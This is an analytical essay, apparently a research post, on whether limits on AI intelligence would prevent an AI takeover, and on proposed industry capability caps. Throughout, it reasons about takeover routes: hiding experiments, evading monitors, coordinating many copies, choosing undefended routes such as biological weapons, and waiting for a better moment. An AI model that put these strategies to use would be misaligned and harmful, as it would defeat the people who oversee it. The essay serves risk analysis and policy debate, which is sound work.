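A mind that fast would get through a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. But Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 1,000 switches covers only a neuron's spike, not the simulation of a whole neuron. Nobody knows how many switches it takes to work out whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand in a row. If it took a million, the speed advantage would shrink to 10 times. The estimate also leaves out how many transistors would have to work side by side and how long data would take to arrive from memory, and it assumes that someone has already found the right computation to run.

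Existing systems are much slower than this. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei put them at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, judging by how fast they read and write. Epoch AI puts human thought at 8 tokens a second, so a mind 10,000 times faster would produce 80,000. Physics therefore seems to allow much faster thinking, whether or not it allows better thinking. Chollet would reply that people can get most of this benefit from tools. That is true of arithmetic, but the only tool that could do a year of general thinking in an hour would be a very fast AI.

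### Kevin Kelly's objections

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay by *Wired*'s founding executive editor, Kevin Kelly, rejects the idea of a mind that is simply better than ours. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make it superhuman. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything, just as no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Since nothing else in the physical world seems to be infinite, he thinks intelligence is probably finite too, and he asks why the maximum shouldn't be at our level or only a short distance away.

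The last step doesn't follow. A limit on intelligence could be far above the human level, just as the highest possible temperature, if there is one, is far above room temperature. The point about trade-offs is stronger, and it counts against scenarios in which one machine suddenly becomes best at everything. But an AI could use many specialised systems, and a takeover would require only a sufficient combination of skills. Kelly expects AIs to exceed us in many dimensions. He also wrote that there was no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially, but METR's time horizons have since provided such evidence for technical tasks.

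### Did people get clever, or did they learn from one another?

A more serious argument for a low ceiling comes from the essay *Limits to Learning*, which draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). It argues that people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they copy what others have already discovered. Almost everything clever that a person does, even counting to a hundred, began with someone else. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit lived well, because the explorers had never learned to build igloos or hunt the local animals. The essay concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none".

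That goes too far. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra, so something about the human brain must make so much copying possible. But the weaker claim, that people owe most of their abilities to accumulated knowledge, is plausible. If it is right, the main limit on a mind is what it has had a chance to learn, and making it cleverer soon stops helping much. The essay gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human experience of Go within days because it could learn from practically unlimited games against itself. There is no similar way to practise taking over the world, so anyone trying it for the first time would lack the necessary experience and could get it only by "trying and conspicuously failing".

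One reply is that AIs can share knowledge more easily than people can, because a company can copy a trained AI exactly. If so, a large group of AIs could have a very high ceiling even if each AI had a low one.

An AI also doesn't have to learn everything from its own failures. Sotala notes that chess players improve mostly by studying published games, guessing each move and checking the answer. An AI could similarly study past coups and conquests, as Pizarro learned from Cortés, and it could practise breaking into computers without attempting a takeover. But nobody has ever run an economy without people, so an AI would have no record of it to study, and a first attempt would probably go wrong in ways that people could see. *Limits to Learning* therefore gives a good reason to think T is higher than it looks, and a weaker one to think C is low.

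### Tasks that nobody could do much better

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show that the room for improvement on human play varies. Most people learn as children to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess leaves plenty of room to surpass people. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest human rating as 2882, while the best programs are above 3600, which means odds of about 60 to 1 in the program's favour. In pinball, a few bounces make the ball's path so sensitive to tiny differences that neither a person nor a machine can plan the next shot.

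Pinball is an example of chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts a provable ceiling on some abilities, however intelligent the forecaster. Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ that grows at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is

δ × e^(λt)

The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error we can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

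t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The initial error appears only inside the logarithm, so even far more accurate measurements extend the horizon very little. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day (ln 2 ÷ 2), and measuring 1,000 times more accurately adds about 20 days (ln 1,000 ÷ 0.35).

| Improvement in measurement | Days added to the forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
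| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 billion times | 60 |

Better computers and cleverer theories can't get around this, because no measurement is perfect and quantum physics sets a minimum error. In this example, an error the width of an atom would grow to a metre in about 66 days.

Weather forecasters face an even stricter limit. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that forecasts seem to have a fixed horizon that no improvement in measurement can extend. Selz and Craig say in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that a tiny disturbance takes about two weeks to affect the whole planet's weather. The horizon can stay fixed because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. If an error takes 7 days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, 3.5 days to reach the medium-sized ones from smaller ones, 1.75 days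 for the step before that, and so on, the total never exceeds 14 days, however small the initial disturbance.

With very good data, AI can sometimes predict chaotic systems for longer than people expected. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 fairly simple chaotic systems. The best forecasts stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time (1/λ) is the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. By the formula, forecasting that far ahead requires an initial error about 26 billion times smaller than the tolerable error, and nobody could measure an economy or a crowd that precisely.

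### Controlling what one can't predict

Chaos may also limit how well anyone can manipulate people. AI Impacts reports that errors in predicting the activity of neurons typically grow in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. This counts against scenarios in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice and so starts a chain of events that leads to a weapons factory. An AI would also find it harder to rehearse its lies on an exact simulation of the victim.

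But an AI doesn't need to predict a person's every thought. Most employees will open an email from their boss, and a swindler can earn a living from much rougher knowledge of people. AI Impacts accepts that parts of the brain are not chaotic and that some of the chaos may have predictable averages.

It is also possible to control something without predicting everything that will disturb it. A driver can't predict the gusts of wind on a long journey but keeps the car in its lane by steering constantly. Another page by AI Impacts makes a similar point about people, who might be controllable if someone could intervene faster than the errors grow. If errors double every two days and an AI corrects its course every day, they grow by a factor of only about 1.4 between corrections. Secret plans with hundreds of steps fixed in advance are therefore much less plausible than plans that an AI keeps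 adjusting. But to keep adjusting, the AI has to keep watching and acting, which gives people more chances to notice. Watching and acting also become much easier once people have put the AI in every office.

Political forecasting shows that tasks full of uncertainty can still leave room for better performance. Sotala describes a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. Their Brier scores measured how far their estimates were from what happened, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.5 for someone who guesses at random. In the first year, the best volunteers, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. In the second year, the superforecasters improved to 0.07, the score of someone who always gives an 81% chance to the outcome that occurs. They were also more accurate about events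 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

The superforecasters had ordinary human brains, and at least some spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. So most people are evidently well below the ceiling for forecasts a few months ahead, and an AI that could weigh many more causes at once might beat the superforecasters too. There is probably much less room for improvement in forecasts decades ahead. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

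Sotala concludes that no AI could make a single plan for world conquest that covers every possibility. But chess experts don't work out the whole game in advance either, and they still beat novices by responding better to each new position. He therefore thinks the limits on prediction do little to restrict an AI's abilities, and that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible. He argues the point about prediction well, but his case for such a fast takeover is weak because it rests mostly on the lack of any proof that one must take longer.

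### What is left to wait for

Even a mind far above ours would have to wait for things that thinking can't hurry. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when a factory is short of machines, and Amodei thinks we should ask the same about extra intelligence. He lists five things that can hold it back:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow, machines run and people reply at their own pace
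- a shortage of data, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories and too few results to choose between them
- chaos and other kinds of complexity that nobody can untangle
- human constraints such as laws, habits and clinical trials
- the laws of physics, which limit how fast anything can travel and how densely a chip can compute

Kelly makes a similar complaint about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet.

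Amodei expects that greater intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around many of these obstacles. If a project takes twenty experiments of three months each, and researchers need the result of each one to design the next, it will take at least five years, however fast they think. But a cleverer team might choose better experiments, need only eight, and finish in two years. Amodei guesses that many more talented researchers could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is the history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The bacterial immune system behind it had been known since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general, and the delay does seem to have been for lack of an idea.

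Amodei was describing a future in which AI does what people want, and his list changes for a misaligned AI. It would not care about clinical trials or most laws, so some of the human constraints would disappear. But unlike a drug company, it would face opponents and have to hide some of its experiments. As a result, developing a weapon could easily take longer than developing a medicine.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general distinction between capability and power. The best chess program, for example, can beat anyone alive at chess but has no power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces much of the disagreement about AI to a diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). On one view, a more capable AI is more or less automatically a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this,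 so they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

The distinction is right, but how much it protects us depends on whether people keep power from AI. dkalish expects profit and the rivalry between America and China to weaken the obstacles. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles past technologies. Some current agents can also break into a computer to get what they lack, which a chess program can't do.

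### Would a cleverer strategist win?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply the limits on prediction to long-term strategy. They compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and much else, but they expect the AI chief executive to have little advantage because the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-term strategies. If they are right, a misaligned AI would face people who have their own AI engineers and plan nearly as well as it does.

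Barak and Edelman's main evidence is a table of Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors score about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of large companies 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs that involve long-term decisions. AI Impacts suggests another explanation, that leaders also need skills such as charisma, and the people who have those skills are not always the cleverest. The same table also shows scores rising with the size of the company, from 0.4 for heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with at least 250, so intelligence may well help in long-term jobs. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that AI's advantage would be smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

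Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is especially hard for AI to learn through training. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an AI completes a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 1,000-step task only 0.004% of the time, so on the longer task it has almost no successes to learn from. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Since then, companies have used it to train agents that complete some technical tasks that would take a person more than three days. Those tasks are still far shorter than a strategy lasting years, but progress has been faster than their argument suggested.

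An AI also might not need a brilliant strategy to seize control. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs have a simple plan, which is mostly to give good advice and wait for people to hand them more power.

### Ceilings in mathematics

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed that all the steps were valid.

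This is strong evidence against a ceiling near the human level in mathematics, though it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

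It also doesn't show whether Claude thought better than people or just did far more work. If a person could write 100 lines of checked proof a day, 17 million lines would take 680 years at 250 working days a year. No short version exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". C measures what a machine can do, so a result reached through sheer volume of work still counts, though it leaves open the possibility of a low ceiling on the quality of thought.

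In the Sable story, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is about to escape, and it eventually takes over the world. A real AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis, and people are still in control. This is some evidence that an AI can be extraordinary at mathematics while remaining well below T, although Sable would have needed no mathematician to guide it.

For some tasks, mathematicians can calculate a ceiling on performance. Sorting a list of a million items by comparing two at a time takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than about 19 million, so a superintelligence that also sorted by comparing pairs could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by less than 3%.

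Without such a proof, even experts can misjudge where the ceiling is. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n² steps, the number the school method takes. Within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a method that takes about n^1.58 steps. For numbers with a million digits, that is about 300 times fewer, ignoring constant factors. There is still a minimum number of steps, since any method has to read all the digits, but it is much lower than Kolmogorov thought.

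On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Weather forecasts depend on the same equations, but the result is unlikely to let forecasters predict even one day further ahead. Being able to help solve the hardest problem about a fluid doesn't guarantee that an AI can predict what the fluid will do.

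### From theorems to politics and war

Mathematics is close to the best case for AI because software can check proofs, while politics and war have no such check. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results.

Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which chess masters, mathematicians, weather forecasters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. The first group repeatedly face similar problems and soon find out whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a new situation each time and may never find out. So the spectacular results in mathematics come from a field where people also learn reliably, and we should expect much slower progress in fields where they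 don't.

However, a field in which humans perform poorly may still have room for improvement. The superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. In a paper that Sotala quotes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein group warfare with poker as activities in which the best moves reliably improve the chances of success but don't guarantee it.

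A small advantage matters more the more often it can be used. An AI that wins 55% of evenly matched skirmishes has about an 84% chance of winning most of a series of 101, but only a 55% chance if everything depends on a single battle. Breaking into thousands of computers is like the series, while trying to seize a nuclear arsenal is more like the single battle. An AI only slightly better than people should therefore prefer plans made of many small contests, where it can lose some and still succeed.

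## If the path is short, does the ceiling still matter?

Suppose again that human-level AI is at 100 and the takeover threshold T is at 110. An intelligence ceiling C at 105 would be better protection than any law, because it would limit even criminals, hostile states and careless companies. It would fail only if T fell to C, perhaps because armies had put AI in charge of more of their weapons.

A ceiling at 115 is much less reassuring, though it still helps a little. Defences that raised T by six points would permanently prevent a takeover. Companies that had fallen behind would also catch up once the leader hit the ceiling, so no single AI could keep a large lead. But AIs at the ceiling could keep trying, and if they had a 2% chance of taking control each year, their chance over thirty years would be about 45%.

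A ceiling at 300 has no bearing on whether a takeover is possible. Raising T by six points would then only buy time.

### An example with invented probabilities

Nobody knows C or T, so it's more realistic to spread our guesses over several levels. The figures below are invented. "Out of reach" means even AI far above human level couldn't take control.

| | Human level | Somewhat above | Far above | Out of reach |
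|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, first guess | 20% | 30% | 50% | |
| Ceiling, lower guess | 60% | 25% | 15% | |
| Threshold, short path | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Threshold, long path | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% |

On the first guess about the ceiling, AI can certainly reach human level, has an 80% chance of being able to get somewhat above it, and has a 50% chance of being able to get far above it. If C and T are independent, the chance that a takeover is possible on the short path is

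(30% × 1) + (40% × 0.8) + (20% × 0.5) = 72%

The same calculation gives the other three results.

| | First guess about the ceiling | Lower guess | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 72% | 49% | about a third |
| Long path | 37% | 17% | more than half |

These figures are the chances that a takeover is possible, not that one will happen. The lower ceiling reduces the chance by a smaller proportion when the path is short. Even if we were certain that no machine could surpass people, the chance would be 30% on the short path, compared with 5% on the long one.

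The ceiling still matters to people who believe in a short path. The lower guess removes 23 percentage points on the short path and 20 on the long one, so the absolute benefit is about the same. With these numbers, learning about the threshold is more useful, since moving from the short path to the long one takes 35 points off the first result.

### What if defenders have better AI too?

The example treats T as fixed, but defenders can use AI as well. Suppose T starts at 110 and rises by *s* points for every point that AI gains above human level, because hospitals, armies and software companies use the new systems. AI then reaches the threshold at

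100 + 10 / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0, AI catches up with the threshold at 110, as before. If *s* is 0.5, AI has to reach 120, and if *s* is 0.8, it has to reach 150. If *s* is 1 or more, AI never catches up. So the ceiling matters more when defenders do well. With *s* at 0.8, a ceiling at 140 would keep people safe, even though T began only ten points above human level.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a low threshold today that a takeover needs only slightly better AI. The best reply is that *s* differs between routes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. An attacker can pick the route on which defenders have gained least, so an AI that fails to break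 into well-guarded computers might instead use a biological weapon for which nobody has stockpiled vaccines.

Defenders also need AI they can trust. If a hospital's AI shares a hidden fault with the attacker's, giving it more responsibility could lower T. Better AI for defenders could lengthen the path a great deal, but only if people install it widely, on the most neglected routes as well as the easy ones, and have some way to check that they can trust it.

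### How much does "superintelligence" have to mean?

It is easier to argue that AI will soon be slightly better than people than that it will soon be nearly all-powerful, but harder to argue that a slightly better AI would win. Someone who uses "superintelligence" for both kinds of AI can make a weak argument look strong.

The long-path figures show how much difference this makes. AI has an 80% chance of being able to get somewhat above human level, and AI far above human level has a 60% chance of being able to take control. Multiplying the two gives 48%, but the correct answer is 37%, because the AI that is likely to arrive is not the AI that is likely to win. (On the short-path figures, the same mistake happens to give the right answer.)

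In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn anything that can be learned. People can't do that, so on this definition a general AI is already a superintelligence, and Yampolskiy concludes that the debate about how fast takeoff will be "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But the definition only moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage, because we still don't know how long it would take to get from human-level AI to AI that is general in this much stronger sense.

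Barnett and Scher are more careful. They expect AI to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks very soon, but place the most worrying problems later, when AI substantially surpasses "humanity in all strategically relevant activities". An AI that outdoes all of humanity at strategy, weapons and persuasion would very likely win, almost by definition. The claim that needs support is that AI can become that capable, so their argument relies much more on a high ceiling for AI capability than on a low threshold for taking control.

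*Davidmanheim's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts on LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. It might be bounded, as in chess, where a person can still follow what a superhuman program is doing, or it might grow without bound until nobody could understand it. Examples from chess support the bounded kind, but we still lose to chess programs whose moves we can follow.

People who make the short-path argument can avoid the charge of ambiguity by naming a level and keeping to it. Yampolskiy offers a suitable version at the end of the same paper, where he writes that a dangerous AI need only be better than people "in a few strategic domains". This version doesn't depend on any definition of general intelligence, but anyone who uses it has to name the domains and explain how much better the AI would have to be, which Yampolskiy doesn't do.

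### What if human-level AI is already enough?

If T is at or below human level, the argument no longer depends on superintelligence. The world already contains eight billion human-level minds, and no group of them has ever gained permanent control of everyone else. If machines at that level could do so, it would have to be because of something other than their intelligence, such as how fast they run, how easily people can copy them, whether the copies share a goal, or what equipment they control.

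If the path is short, evidence about the ceiling is irrelevant. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hardly any evidence about whether Karnofsky's population of human-level copies would act together.

A person can consistently believe that many copies of a human-level AI might be enough to take over, and that greater intelligence might be enough if the copies aren't. In the example, 30 of the 72 percentage points come from a threshold at human level, and the other 42 require AI to get beyond it. But nobody can put most of the probability on both. If someone is nearly certain that human-level AI could take over, their case depends on the argument about copies, and they should drop the talk of an approaching superintelligence.

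Living alongside human-level AI would also give us some evidence. Suppose that such AIs, if able to take control, would have a 50% chance of doing so within five years. If five years passed without a takeover, the 30% probability that the threshold is at human level should fall to about 18% (0.15 ÷ 0.85). But AIs that couldn't take over, didn't want to, or were waiting for a better moment would all look much the same from outside.

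### Low ceilings and high thresholds may go together

The calculation assumed that C and T were independent, but they may not be. If the world is too chaotic for anyone to plan far ahead, that is a reason to think both that machines can't plan much better than people and that a takeover would take more ability than it seems to.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, one where extra intelligence is very useful and one where it isn't. I made up these figures too, choosing them so that their averages match both the short path and the first guess about the ceiling.

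| | Ceiling: human, somewhat above, far above | Threshold: human, somewhat above, far above, out of reach | Takeover possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is very useful | 0%, 20%, 80% | 50%, 40%, 10%, 0% | 98% |
| Intelligence is less useful | 40%, 40%, 20% | 10%, 40%, 30%, 20% | 40% |

The average is 69%, close to the 72% we got by assuming independence. But evidence about the ceiling now has a much bigger effect. If we learned that the ceiling was as low as in the second row and kept the threshold the same, the chance would fall to 58%. If we also learned from the same evidence that we live in the second kind of world, it would fall to 40%.

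The best objection to the claim that a short path makes the ceiling unimportant is probably that signs of a low ceiling would also weaken the case for a short path. People who think the path is short usually think so partly because they expect intelligence to be very useful, and such signs would undermine that expectation.

The link has limits, though. If engineers ran out of ways to make faster chips, C would fall, but that wouldn't show that intelligence is less useful. And if T is low because governments have given AI control of their factories and armies, it could stay low even if extra intelligence achieves little.

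### A ceiling by agreement

If no natural ceiling is low enough, people could try to impose one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post of 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". AI companies would agree on the limits, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before going past each one. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow".

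In principle, a limit should work this way, because the cap can rise whenever T does. But greater human ability raises T only if people would still have that ability in a conflict with AI. For example, an analyst who does twice as much work with an AI assistant is no harder to overpower if the assistant is what goes wrong.

The two paths call for very different caps. Using the first guess about the ceiling, and supposing that everyone obeys:

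| Cap on AI | Takeover possible, short path | Takeover possible, long path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% |
| Somewhat above human level | 62% | 17% |
| Human level | 30% | 5% |

A cap somewhat above human level removes more than half of the danger if the path is long, but only about a seventh if it is short. Altman and Brockman's limits apply to superintelligence, which is by definition well beyond people, so if the path is short, most of the danger lies below them. The proposal's effect then depends almost entirely on where the first limit is set, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say. It also doesn't name anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal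 a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first proposal, but it will be accurate if nobody ever specifies where the limit is.

An agreed cap also differs from a natural ceiling because people can break it. In the earlier case, T rises by half a point for each point that defenders' AI gains. If everyone's AI improves together, it reaches T at 120. If defenders obey a cap at 110, T stays at 115, and an AI whose company breaks the cap needs to reach only 115. A cap that most companies obey could therefore make a takeover easier for the AI of a company that doesn't.

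### Can anyone measure what the cap would limit?

A cap requires a numerical measure of intelligence, whereas comparing C with T only requires knowing which is greater. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who admitted in 1923 that intelligence, when measured, is "what the tests test". A cap could still work if test scores rose and fell with the abilities that matter in a takeover.

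OpenAI favours perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model assigns a probability p to each token of a text in turn. The log-perplexity, which is essentially the pretraining loss discussed earlier, is the average of −ln p over the tokens, and the perplexity is e raised to that average. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, because e^0.69 is about 2. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" to appear at log-perplexities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

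Nobody else knows either. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score. So even if we knew which abilities a takeover required, we couldn't yet mark T on this scale.

The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose the values of −ln p for a passage add up to 1,000 for two equally good models. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other splits it into 1,300, its log-perplexity is 0.77, and it seems much closer to the limit. Companies can easily correct this by dividing by the number of characters instead, as long as everyone agrees to.

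Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared limits in December but found three drawbacks in this measure. The first, already mentioned, is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

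Second, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from the same reply, that companies could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better ways to train models.

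Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evading monitoring is the most relevant of these to T, since nearly every route depends on secrecy. Kaplan's objections are persuasive, and they come from a competitor of OpenAI, but they count against using perplexity alone, whereas Pachocki suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

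Under Pachocki's version, companies would stop at the first limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning. Another advantage of this version is that companies could tell whether they had reached the milestone without knowing where T is. But they would still need to stop below T, and on a short path it might already be too late for that.

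### Does a cap help if numbers matter?

A cap on ability doesn't limit how many copies of a permitted model a company can run. Suppose that a single AI would need an ability of 130 to take control, and that every tenfold increase in the number of copies acting together lowers this by 5 points:

T = 130 − 5 × log₁₀(number of copies)

A thousand copies would then need an ability of 115, ten thousand would need 110, and a million would need only 100. A cap just below 110 is safe as long as fewer than ten thousand copies can act together. The capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a group of a thousand copies grew at that rate, it would reach ten thousand in about 18 months, and the cap would no longer protect anyone, even if every company had complied with it.

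A cap might even increase the number of copies, since a company that can't train a better model can use its spare chips to run more copies of the one it has. In this example, doubling the number of copies lowers T by only 1.5 points, so a cap that kept AI from gaining ten points would still be well worth having, though it wouldn't stay sufficient.

Some researchers would rather limit computing power than ability. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers this because, he argues, a cap on models lets companies go on accumulating better methods, which they could use all at once when the cap ends or which China could steal. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define which uses of computing power such a cap should cover. It proposes restricting the computing power companies use to improve AI,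 while leaving room for safety research and for customers' use, partly because outside access spreads power more widely.

That is a sensible way to slow progress towards a high threshold, but it does little to limit the number of copies, most of which work for customers. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would cover both the development and deployment of frontier AI, so it could also limit the number of copies. They concede that it would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI.

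Monitoring a large number of AI copies is more feasible than it might seem. Suppose a million copies each take 100 actions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand. That makes 100,000 false alarms a day. If each person could check 200, a company would need 500 people, which a large company could afford. But more staff wouldn't help if the copies had learned what the monitor misses, because the same trick would work for all of them.

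If the number of copies matters, an effective limit would have to cover how many can act together and what they can control, as well as how intelligent each one is. A company could keep copies that work for different customers from communicating, and an army could refuse to put one model in charge of both its weapons and its supplies. Neither rule requires measuring intelligence. Both would have drawbacks, because customers want agents that can work with other agents, and running one model everywhere is cheaper than maintaining several.
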